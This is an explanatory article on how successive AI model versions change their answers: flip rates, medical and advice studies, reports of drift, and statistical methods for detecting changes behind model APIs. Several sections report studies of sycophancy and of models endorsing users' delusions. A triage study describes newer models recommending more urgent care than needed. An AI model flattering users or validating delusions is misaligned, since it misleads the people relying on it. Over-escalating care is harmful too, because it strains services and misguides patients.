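Yan and colleagues began counting negative flips in image classifiers in 2021. In the 2024 paper *MUSCLE*, researchers at Apple counted them in small language models they had fine-tuned for particular tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%. But the answers to 10.3% of all questions changed from right to wrong, and slightly more changed from wrong to right.

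Apple's remedy was to train the model further, teaching it to imitate the old version wherever it would get the next token wrong and the new version everywhere else. This removed about 40% of the negative flips on HellaSwag and raised accuracy to 79.5%. The method helped much less when the new version was far better than the old one, and only someone who can train the model can use it. *MUSCLE* also argues for counting changes from one wrong answer to another, because users learn how a model fails and work around it.

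In August 2026, Sheng and Lu published flip rates for more recent updates. They tested openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions
- GPQA, 448 very hard multiple-choice questions
- GSM8K, 1,319 school math problems
- MATH, 5,000 harder math problems
- HumanEval and MBPP, 164 and 500 programming tasks

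The table gives the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% | 41.5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% | 29.4% | 8.1% | 20.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 28.3% | 30.2% | 23.6% | 55.2% | 23.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% | 44.9% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 11.7% |
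| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% | 47.2% | 4.9% | 17.7% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1, which lost 0.6 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. Sheng and Lu also tested the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but treated it separately because the new model was so much stronger.

The highest rates partly reflect guessing. On GPQA, the models scored not far above the 25% expected from choosing randomly among four options. A model that guessed every answer would lose three-quarters of its right answers on a second attempt, with or without an update. Flips were much rarer where the old version was reliably right, as Qwen2.5 was on GSM8K. The models also answered the multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. Today's leading models are much larger and usually reason before they answer, so a pharmacist who uses one shouldn't expect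 it to lose a quarter of its right answers at the next update.

Sheng and Lu ran each version once per question. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, ran each version ten times on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions about law, physics, psychology and economics. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Cacioli classed 15.3% of the questions as reliably better, 12.7% as reliably worse and the rest as unchanged. A shift of two right answers in ten was enough to count as reliable, though a question that an unchanged model gets right half the time would shift that far about half the time by chance. But 84% of the changes classed as reliable were shifts of at least four in ten.

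Cacioli also compared the ten runs with a single run at temperature 0 for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. In the single run, 329 questions flipped in either direction, but 83 of these had not reliably changed across the ten runs. If the same holds for Sheng and Lu's models, up to a quarter of the flips in the table may be noise. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

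Different models got worse in different subjects. Qwen 3 improved in physics, psychology and economics but got worse in law, with five reliable losses for every four gains. Llama 3.1 improved in law but got worse in physics. Someone who switched to Qwen 3 for its higher average but asked it mostly about law would probably have been better off with the old version, though the margin is narrow.

### Can anything predict a flip?

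If users knew which answers were likely to flip, they could check them by hand or send those questions to the old version. Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that software could compute while the model answers. Some of the signs they tried use only one version, such as the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much the update changed the probability of a given answer.

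Each sign's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed right. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect sign would score 1. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's low confidence in its answer scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions that the old version had answered correctly. Users often don't know which questions those are, and over all the questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. On the harder math problems and on code, signs that compare the two versions added useful information more often, though not for every update. No sign was best throughout, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

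On MMLU-Pro, the flips were largely questions on which the old version had been unsure, and its low confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 as a predictor of flips. On HumanEval it scored between 0.44 and 0.64, not much better than chance, so a programmer couldn't count on the old model's most confident correct answers staying correct after the update.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version, which in one case caught 40% of the negative flips. This can also introduce errors, because the old version gets some questions wrong that the new one would have gotten right. Only one of the three cases they examined gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three tasks. Many of the signs also depend on probabilities and other values inside the model, which customers of closed services generally can't see.

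### Medical exams and medical advice

Later GPT models have mostly done better on medical exams. *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology* tested three models on the same 149 questions from Japanese specialist exams. GPT-3.5 got 40.3% right, GPT-4 67.8% and GPT-5 76.5%, although the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was barely statistically significant. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiology Examination* found almost no gain on 120 questions from a Polish exam. ChatGPT-4 scored 77.5% and ChatGPT-5 79.2%, a difference of two questions.

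*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) found no overall improvement in accuracy with newer releases when models advised people whether to see a doctor. The study gave 22 OpenAI models the same 45 cases, based on real people who had described their symptoms online. Each model judged every case ten times, choosing between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's appointment and self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the right choices. The most accurate model was o1-mini, an early reasoning model, with 74%.

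Reasoning models had been getting better at recognizing people who didn't need a doctor until the spring of 2025, when the trend reversed. Of o4-mini-high's 450 answers, 140 were wrong, and 96 of those recommended more urgent care than necessary. GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave 217 wrong answers, and all but one recommended more urgent care than necessary. Only 130 answers concerned self-care cases, so at least 86 of GPT-5.2's errors must have recommended emergency care to people who needed an ordinary appointment. GPT-5.2 was right 52% of the time, less often than a model that recommended an ordinary appointment to everyone, which would have been right 67% of the time.

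Whether GPT-5.2 is the worse advisor depends on the consequences of each model's errors. The older model recommended too little care 44 times, and GPT-5.2 did so once. A parent alone at night with a sick child might therefore prefer GPT-5.2, but the manager of a crowded emergency department might well prefer the older model. Performance on emergencies is harder to judge because only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. GPT-5 missed them in 5 of 40 attempts, and no other model missed any.

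The 22 also include small, cheap models that OpenAI never meant as replacements for its large ones, which makes a steady trend harder to see.

### Personal advice and sycophancy

Advice has improved most clearly in conversations with people who are losing touch with reality. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K2 play the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT's ordinary chat window and graded every reply for harmful behavior, such as treating a delusion as true or raising the emotional stakes. GPT-4o showed about three times as much of this behavior per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity.

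The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that. GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a real user might need it most. GPT-5 still made nearly one sycophantic remark per turn and rarely pushed back. The sample is small and the two graders agreed only moderately, but a threefold difference is large enough to take seriously.

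For everyday problems, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 brought no such benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had both models reply to 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The raters, 161 people with jobs such as teaching, counseling and human resources, didn't know who had written which reply. They scored GPT-4o slightly higher on almost everything, including effectiveness, clarity and warmth. GPT-5 did better only on sycophancy. When the raters ranked the replies, the difference between the models was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that GPT-5 was no better. The raters judged only how good the advice looked, since nobody in the study followed it.

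Sycophancy can rise in one release and fall in the next. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models on the same 350 prompts, which invited them to accept false claims, excuse bad behavior or praise the user's intellect. Without special instructions, average sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Averaged over all the instructions Keough tried, the best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43, so a user who skipped Gemini 2.5 might have noticed no difference.

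Keough's measurements have some weaknesses. The main judge was a Gemini model that was itself being tested, and the human raters who checked it were Keough and four acquaintances, three of them relatives. But the rise in sycophancy from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 is large. Keough also found that a short system prompt telling the models to correct false premises lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16, a bigger change than the one between the two Gemini versions. If a provider changes the system prompt and the model at the same time, a user can't tell which change made the advisor more or less candid.

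Anthropic has reported a small improvement in sycophancy from Claude Opus 5 to its successor, Opus 5.5. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the average sycophancy score in the company's automated audit fell from 1.77 to 1.60 on a ten-point scale. Each average comes from about 4,000 test investigations, but Anthropic designed and ran the audit itself.

Despite these rises and falls, sycophancy across the industry seems not to have changed much overall. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots the sycophancy of many models against their release dates and finds no significant trend since 2024. Every model in the comparison gave users more reasons for their view than against it. Users therefore can't count on the next version to be less sycophantic.

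### Changes under a single name

All these studies compare releases or dated snapshots. Users could in principle have known that the model was different, although someone using ChatGPT in 2023 would have seen the name GPT-4 in both March and June. Measurements of change under the same model name are harder to find, because someone must have run the same test before and after an unannounced change.

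Partly by luck, Kirgis and colleagues had an earlier test to compare with their own. In mid-August 2025, the SpiralBench benchmark team had used the same 14 conversation openings to test gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that gave developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. The team found roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the ratio had reversed to a similar degree. The alias for GPT-4o gave about the same results both times, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are less likely to explain the reversal. It came around the time OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize emotional distress, but Kirgis and colleagues don't establish the cause.

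The aliases were also an imperfect guide to ChatGPT. OpenAI offered them so that developers could test the models used in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through its alias as in the chat window.

### Law, money and confidence

None of these studies tested successive versions on a client's legal problem or a saver's investment decision. Cacioli's law and economics questions come from a multiple-choice test, and results from OpenAI's models show that performance on exams and in giving advice can differ widely in medicine. Legal and tax advice is also hard to test repeatedly because the law, like the safe dose of a drug, can change between runs.

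The medical and personal-advice comparisons also stop at GPT-5.2 or earlier, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6. Recruiting raters and publishing a study takes months, so evidence about advice tends to describe models that many people no longer use.

These studies also don't compare how confident successive versions sound with how often they are right. Sheng and Lu measure confidence as a probability inside the model, which users normally don't see. That missing comparison is the most serious gap for the pharmacist, who decides which answers to look up by how sure the model sounds.

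## Can people notice drift through ordinary use?

Published comparisons appear months after an update, so in the meantime most people judge an advisor by how it feels to use. Their impressions have sometimes been right. Users noticed the faults in Claude before Anthropic's tests detected them, and Willison (2026) concluded that their complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems". After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the broadcaster Samaa TV reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted it "seemed way dumber" for part of a day because the software that picks a model for each message had stopped working. In May 2026, according to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI acknowledged that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours.

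These cases can't show how often such complaints are right, because providers rarely publish investigations that find no problem. The complaints of summer 2026 are more typical, since most never got a clear answer.

### Complaints from July to September 2026

In July, some users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol thought it was drifting. In the forum thread *5.6 SOL should be renamed 5.6 SOL drift edition*, a contributor who used the model for structured research reported a change on July 14 and 15. Another contributor was delighted with the model and estimated that it was at least a twofold improvement over GPT-5.5.

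Vaughan (2026) reports in *The 272K Reality* that between July 12 and 19 the average wait for a full reply in Codex rose from about 18 seconds to 59. Users also found that the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, had shrunk without notice from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right. But a smaller window fills up sooner, so Codex has to summarize long sessions more often, and OpenAI had found in 2025 that performance fell with each summary. Some users may therefore have gotten worse answers even though the model's weights had not changed.

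In August, people who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT complained of hasty, shallow answers. Some found the name gpt-5.5-mini in the technical data behind the replies, although the label in the chat still read 5.6 Sol. In the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, OpenAI staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models based on account activity, even for paying customers. They declined to describe the checks behind these limits. Their reply makes the users' suspicion plausible, but we can't tell from it how many people got the smaller model. In *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, another user called a similar change "immediate, substantial, reproducible" but said they couldn't verify which model had answered.

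GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and within about a week much of the praise online had turned into complaints. According to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, people writing in Chinese complained most, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to cheaper models. The article suggested a shortage of computing power as the cause but gave no measurements.

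On September 12, Tibo, who leads Codex at OpenAI, announced that his team had worked with some of these users and fixed several faults. 财闻's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题* (2026), a Chinese report of his post, lists three:

- Skills, which are saved instructions for particular jobs, were activating too often or stopping Astra from checking its own work. Users had written them for earlier models.
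- An optional experiment in managing long conversations could make Astra stop early or reply to an old message. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users, and OpenAI switched it off.
- Some of the engines that run the model had the wrong configuration, which measurably lowered quality for the requests they handled. OpenAI removed them.

So some of the complaints were justified. But the report doesn't give the size of the loss or the number of requests affected, or mention routing to cheaper models. The trouble with old skills may not have been a decline, since they could have misfired from Astra's first day. On September 15 OpenAI released a new version of its software. According to 快科技, it helped some users but didn't fix the problem.

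Users also shared a web page for checking whether they were really getting Astra. It gave the model three random challenges and checked the model's "random" numbers for patterns typical of a GPT model. At best, this could identify the model, but it couldn't show whether the model's advice had become worse. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing Astra's answers in its first days with its answers a week later, so the broader claim that it declined after launch remains open.

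Some users were disappointed with Astra because the new model didn't suit their work, not because it had declined. Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, called it incredibly impressive but didn't know how to use it for real software engineering. He had let it work for 35 hours on an experimental version of Python, using about four billion tokens, and got nothing of value. Schmalbach (2026), in *My First Week With GPT-6 Astra*, rated the model "very good" but still went back to GPT-5.5. On a forum, such verdicts are easy to mistake for evidence that the model has been getting worse.

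### Why an unchanged advisor can seem worse

快科技 remarked that complaints like these appear within days of almost every new model's release. Providers may cut costs once the launch is over, or users may change, and the complaints would look much the same in either case.

People tend to bring harder tasks to an advisor that has done well on easy ones. Suppose it gets 95% of easy questions right and 70% of hard ones. If a fifth of a user's questions are hard, it is wrong 10% of the time. If that share grows to three-fifths, its error rate doubles to 20%, even though the model has not changed.

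Users' habits can change too. In *Is Quick Parsing making Gemini stupid?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one contributor had noticed over several years that people often start a project happy and then feel the AI getting "dumber". The contributor blamed badly organized projects and users who had become too comfortable or tired. This is one person's impression, but Tibo found something consistent with it in 2025. Codex users were connecting more and more outside tools to the model, while simpler setups did better in OpenAI's tests. Old instructions can also work poorly with a new model, and OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit theirs.

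Launches also raise expectations. *It's just a model* (Duke, 2026) describes the jarring contrast between the excitement over Astra and the experience of using it, and notes that much of the early attention went to games and 3D images that looked good. Luck also raises some users' expectations. An advisor that is right 80% of the time will answer the first ten questions correctly for about one user in nine. Those users are likely to be its greatest enthusiasts, and on average they will see two errors in the next ten answers, even if the advisor hasn't changed.

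Users may also misjudge an advisor because they remember one absurd answer for weeks and forget 30 dull, correct ones. A user who reads that an advisor has gotten worse may start looking for mistakes, and will find plenty even if it has always been wrong one time in ten. Expecting an improvement could similarly lead users to look for better answers. In June 2026, DigitalToday reported that ChatGPT users suspected OpenAI of quietly switching to a better model because the answers had improved.

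### Trust after an update

Even people who know an advisor well can misjudge it after it improves. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers for a game in which they judged whether objects on a production line were defective. An AI recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or work out the answer independently, at a cost. Accepting a wrong recommendation lost more money than accepting a right one earned, so workers benefited from learning which kinds of object the AI got wrong.

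Partway through, the researchers gave some workers a more accurate AI and let others keep the old one. Some of the workers with a new AI got one that made mistakes on the kinds of object where they had already learned to distrust the old AI. Others got one that made mistakes on kinds the old AI had judged correctly. This last group did worse than the workers who kept the less accurate AI.

An update can make an AI more accurate and still lead its users to make more mistakes. Suppose the old AI is right about 80 of 100 objects and wrong about the other 20, all of them small and blue. Workers learn to check the small blue ones and accept the rest, so they act on none of the AI's errors. The new AI is right about 90 objects, including every small blue one, but wrong about ten large red ones. Workers who keep their old habit check 20 correct recommendations unnecessarily and accept ten wrong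 ones, when before they accepted none.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. This equals one minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it. Bansal's group argued for designing updates to be compatible in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). A developer can raise compatibility by penalizing new mistakes more heavily in training, but this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to reduce this trade-off by tailoring the update to each user. The gains ranged from about 4% for some groups to 60% for another.

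The workers in the production-line game learned the result of every decision, so they could at least discover that their habits no longer worked. Other experiments suggest that people react to mistakes they can see. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right after seeing how confident it was. Even a few answers with misleading confidence damaged their trust and their results, and recovery was very slow. A brief fault could therefore leave users too suspicious of an advisor that the provider has already fixed.

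When people can't see a model's mistakes, they may not adjust their reliance on it at all, or may adjust it in the wrong direction. Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied on a model more when cases were unlike those in its training data, even though models are often less accurate on such cases. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that people with no information about a model's accuracy judged it partly by how often it agreed with them on questions where they felt sure.

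None of these experiments followed people through a real update to a language model, and most used simple classification tasks. Still, Lu and Yin's result is worrying for anyone who relies on an AI advisor, because a sycophantic model agrees with the user more often.

### Drift that people like

If an update makes an advisor more agreeable, people who use agreement as a sign of accuracy will trust it more as it gets worse, so they have no reason to complain. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 did provoke complaints, but its flattery was extreme. If a model went from backing users' plans in 50% of conversations to 60%, users might think it had become more perceptive.

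Extra confidence can please people in the same way. The pharmacist would work faster with the overconfident new version and might well prefer it, even though she would be acting on more errors.

Users sometimes protest when a provider takes a flattering model away. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people on Reddit said the older model had served them better, and Altman said OpenAI was looking into letting subscribers keep it, according to Samaa TV. Those users may have been right about everyday advice, since Kumar and colleagues' raters also slightly preferred GPT-4o there. But GPT-4o was much more harmful than GPT-5 in Kirgis and colleagues' conversations about delusions, so a count of complaints would have made the update look like a regression even though the new model was safer in those conversations.

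### What 20 answers can reveal

Checking answers against a reliable source avoids many of these problems, but one person can rarely check enough answers. Suppose a user has an advisor that has been wrong 10% of the time. After each update she checks 20 answers, expects about two errors, and treats five or more as a sign of trouble. If each answer is independently wrong with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* errors is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are wrong. The chance that she sees five or more errors is the sum of these probabilities for *k* from 5 to 20.

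If the error rate is still 10%, the alarm goes off about 4% of the time. If the update has doubled the error rate to 20%, the alarm goes off only about 37% of the time, so she will miss the change more often than not. Lowering the alarm's threshold would catch more real increases but also cause more false alarms, and raising it would do the opposite.

| Errors needed for an alarm | False alarm at a 10% error rate | Doubling to 20% caught |
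|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 79% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 20% |

She could repeat the check every month with 20 new answers. With the threshold at five, she would have about a 75% chance of catching the doubling within three months, but she would act on the worse advice in the meantime. Over a year with no change, she would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm.

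The calculation also overstates how easily she would notice drift, because it assumes that she knows the old error rate, recognizes every mistake and checks a random sample of answers. Someone who checks only the answers that sound unsure will learn very little about the ones that sound certain.

### Pooling reports

If fifty such users pooled their checks, they would have 1,000 answers and expect about 100 errors. If they raised an alarm at 120 errors, they would have a false alarm about 2% of the time, almost never miss a doubling of the error rate, and catch a rise from 10% to 13% more than 80% of the time. Formal sample-size calculations can show how many answers are needed to detect smaller changes.

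People post their complaints on forums and leave out the checks that went well. If a million people each checked 20 answers from an unchanged advisor with a 10% error rate, about 43,000 of them would see five or more errors. If 1% of those people posted about it, forums would receive about 430 sincere complaints about a decline that hadn't happened. If a popular thread encouraged 5% to post, the number would rise to more than 2,000 with no change in the model. A real increase in errors could produce the same rise, so a reader couldn't tell from the number of posts whether the advisor had become less reliable.

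Complaints are more useful when investigators can connect them to technical records. During the Codex investigation of 2025, Tibo and his colleagues changed the program's feedback command to trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 problems a day. They also checked whether users on particular machines or software versions were more likely to stop using Codex. This check covers people who never complain, but it would miss a model that had become more flattering, because people would probably keep using it.

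Pooling can also hide a regression that affects only a few people. Suppose five of the 50 users work in dialysis units, and an update doubles the error rate on their questions alone. The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11%, and the alarm at 120 errors goes off about 17% of the time. The five would be more likely to detect the change if they pooled only their own 100 answers, where expected errors would rise from 10 to 20.

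## How can an outsider tell that the model behind a service has changed?

An outsider can check whether the model has changed by sending the same prompts in May and in June and testing whether the replies still follow the same pattern. This is much easier than catching a rise in the advisor's error rate, which users can do by pooling their checked answers, because nobody has to know the right answers. The cheapest published method sends one very short request an hour and costs about 14 cents a year.

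### Two samples

Statisticians treat this as a two-sample test. Suppose the pharmacist asks her advisor 20 times in May whether two drugs are safe together, and it replies "avoid" 12 times. In June she asks another 20 times and gets "avoid" 19 times. The model may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance. To check, she can write the 40 answers on cards, shuffle them and deal them into two piles of 20. If she does this thousands of times, the piles will differ by seven or more "avoids" in only about 2% of the deals, so an unchanged model would rarely produce such a gap.

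This is a permutation test, and the 2% is its p-value. The May answers come from a distribution P, which gives every possible answer a probability, and the June answers come from a distribution Q. The p-value is how often chance alone would make two samples differ at least this much if P = Q. If it is below a limit chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester concludes that something has changed.

Real answers are harder to compare because they can be hundreds of tokens long, and two long answers are almost never identical, even from the same model. A useful test needs to either measure how similar two answers are or avoid long answers.

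### Comparing whole answers

The best-known test of whole answers comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It works like this:

1. Choose a set of prompts. For their main experiments they took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, at most 50 tokens long.
3. Take every pair of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
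4. Average these counts for pairs within the first sample, within the second, and across the two. Add the two "within" averages and subtract twice the "across" average.
5. Shuffle the answers between the samples many times to see how large this number gets by chance.

Suppose two May answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two June answers at 22, and a May answer and a June answer at 15. The result, which statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If the model hadn't changed, the three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

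Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, after quantizing them or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected these changes in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected fine-tuning in more than half of trials after only 42 training steps. This worked even when the new training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so the prompts don't need to resemble the new training data.

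In the summer of 2024, they used the test on 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. The reference sample came from Meta's published weights, not from an earlier date, so the audit measured how closely each endpoint matched the original model, not whether it had drifted over time. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Its version of the smaller Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. No audit cost more than a dollar. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and says the company didn't see the results before publication.

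In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had less success with the same test. Using similar prompts on three smaller models, they detected quantization less than 20% of the time. They had some success with larger models, but not when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. The test would therefore probably have missed the Claude misrouting of August 2025, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour.

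A test can also compare features of the writing instead of matching tokens. *You've Changed* uses linguistic and psycholinguistic features, and can tell different language models apart. But distinguishing two models is easier than detecting a small change in one. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the writing of four models from that of their quantized copies, the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

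### Tracking the probabilities of one token

A sampled answer shows which token the model produced at each step but not how probable the alternatives were. Some services also return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its most likely tokens. A token with a 60% chance has a log probability of about −0.51. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the log probabilities for a single output token are enough to detect a change in the model.

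Their prompt is the letter "x". They send it repeatedly, ask for one token each time, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. Even when nothing has changed, these vary a little from one request to the next, for the reasons Thinking Machines described, so the method compares averages. If āᵢ is token *i*'s average log probability in the earlier sample, b̄ᵢ its average in the later one, and *n* the number of different tokens seen, the test computes

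S = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

S is the average size of the change in a token's log probability. A service returns only its top few candidates, so a token is sometimes missing from a reply. The method then substitutes the lowest log probability in that reply, since the missing token's log probability can't be higher.

Here is an invented example with three requests before an update, three after it, and two candidate tokens:

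| Token | Before | Average | After | Average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.61 | −0.61 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.19 | −1.19 | −1.03, −1.05, −1.04 | −1.04 | 0.15 |

S is (0.10 + 0.15)/2 = 0.125. There are 20 ways to divide six requests into two groups of three. Only the true division and its mirror image give an S this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. With three requests on each side, the p-value can never be lower than 10%, however large the change. With ten on each side, there are 184,756 possible divisions, and a clear change can bring the p-value close to zero.

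Even the reply to "x" could reveal an update aimed at, say, medical questions, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter weights throughout the model, and nearly every prompt uses those weights. The effect on the reply to any one prompt may be tiny, but log probabilities are precise enough to show it.

### Watching for a broken tie

Many services don't return log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts where a tiny change in the model would visibly change the text. They found that this happens with prompts they call border inputs, where two tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's most likely choice in the reply.

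Ties are useful because a low temperature makes small changes in the tied scores easy to detect. The model gives each token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to e^(*z*/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens are exactly tied and no other comes close, each is chosen half the time at any temperature. If an update then raises one token's score by just 0.01, that token is chosen 50.25% of the time at temperature 1, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, the odds in its favor are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the other token almost never appears. If one token had started two points ahead, it would have been chosen every time at this temperature both before and after the update, and the tester would have seen no change.

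Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. As temperature approaches zero, the ratio of the signal from a small change to the sampling noise grows without limit if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if one token leads.

The tester first sends thousands of very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature the service allows, and keeps those that produce more than one first token. When two tokens are exactly tied as the most likely first token, all three responses start with the same one a quarter of the time, so this search finds about three-quarters of such ties. The tester then samples each of these prompts 50 times to record how often each token appears.

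Later, the tester sends five of these prompts three times each and compares the new frequencies with the old ones. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that a given prompt returns the same token all three times is about one in four, and the chance that all five prompts do so is about 1 in 1,000. If the update has broken all five ties, every prompt will almost always return the same token all three times.

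Exact ties, which in theory should almost never occur, are common in practice because computers round the scores and because batching and other variations shift them slightly between requests. With 1,000 short prompts per endpoint, the researchers found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints. Border inputs mostly don't carry over from one model to another, so the tester may have to search again after each change.

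### Accuracy and cost

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods fairly. It uses 58 altered copies of a model, ranging from barely different to badly damaged. The alterations include fine-tuning on between 1 and 512 conversations, deleting some weights, and adding random noise to the weights. A method's score is the chance that it rates a comparison between the original and an altered copy as more suspicious than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

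The two Chauvin papers report different costs for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices because they count different amounts of work. The 2025 paper's 14 cents covers one request an hour, and the tester needs several hours of requests before running a test. The 2026 paper's $2.20 covers all 15 requests of a border-input check every hour.

| Paper and models tested | Method | TinyChange score | Cost per year |
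|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, five models | Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 2025, five models | Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| 2025, five models | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| 2026, nine models | Border-input tracking | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 2026, nine models | Model equality testing at temperature 0 | 0.88 | $67 |

Log-probability tracking beat the algebra questions by less than the margin of error, so its clear advantage over them is its lower price. It was also far more sensitive to some small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while model equality testing did so only when half of them were gone. Border-input tracking scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step. The same researchers designed both the new methods and the benchmark, and they tested only small models, with at most 9 billion parameters.

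A detector sensitive enough to react to one step of fine-tuning will raise many alarms the pharmacist could safely ignore, because a step that small is very unlikely to change any advice she gets.

### What monitoring has found

Anyone who tests every hour must also guard against false alarms. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, an endpoint that never changed would trigger about 438 false alarms a year. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of problem online change-point detection, where the goal is to catch a shift quickly while keeping false alarms rare.

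Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict rule to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025. They compared each endpoint's last 24 hourly replies with the 24 before, and counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that a typical candidate token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The invented update in the example above had an S of 0.125, so it would not have counted.

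Even so, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
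| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
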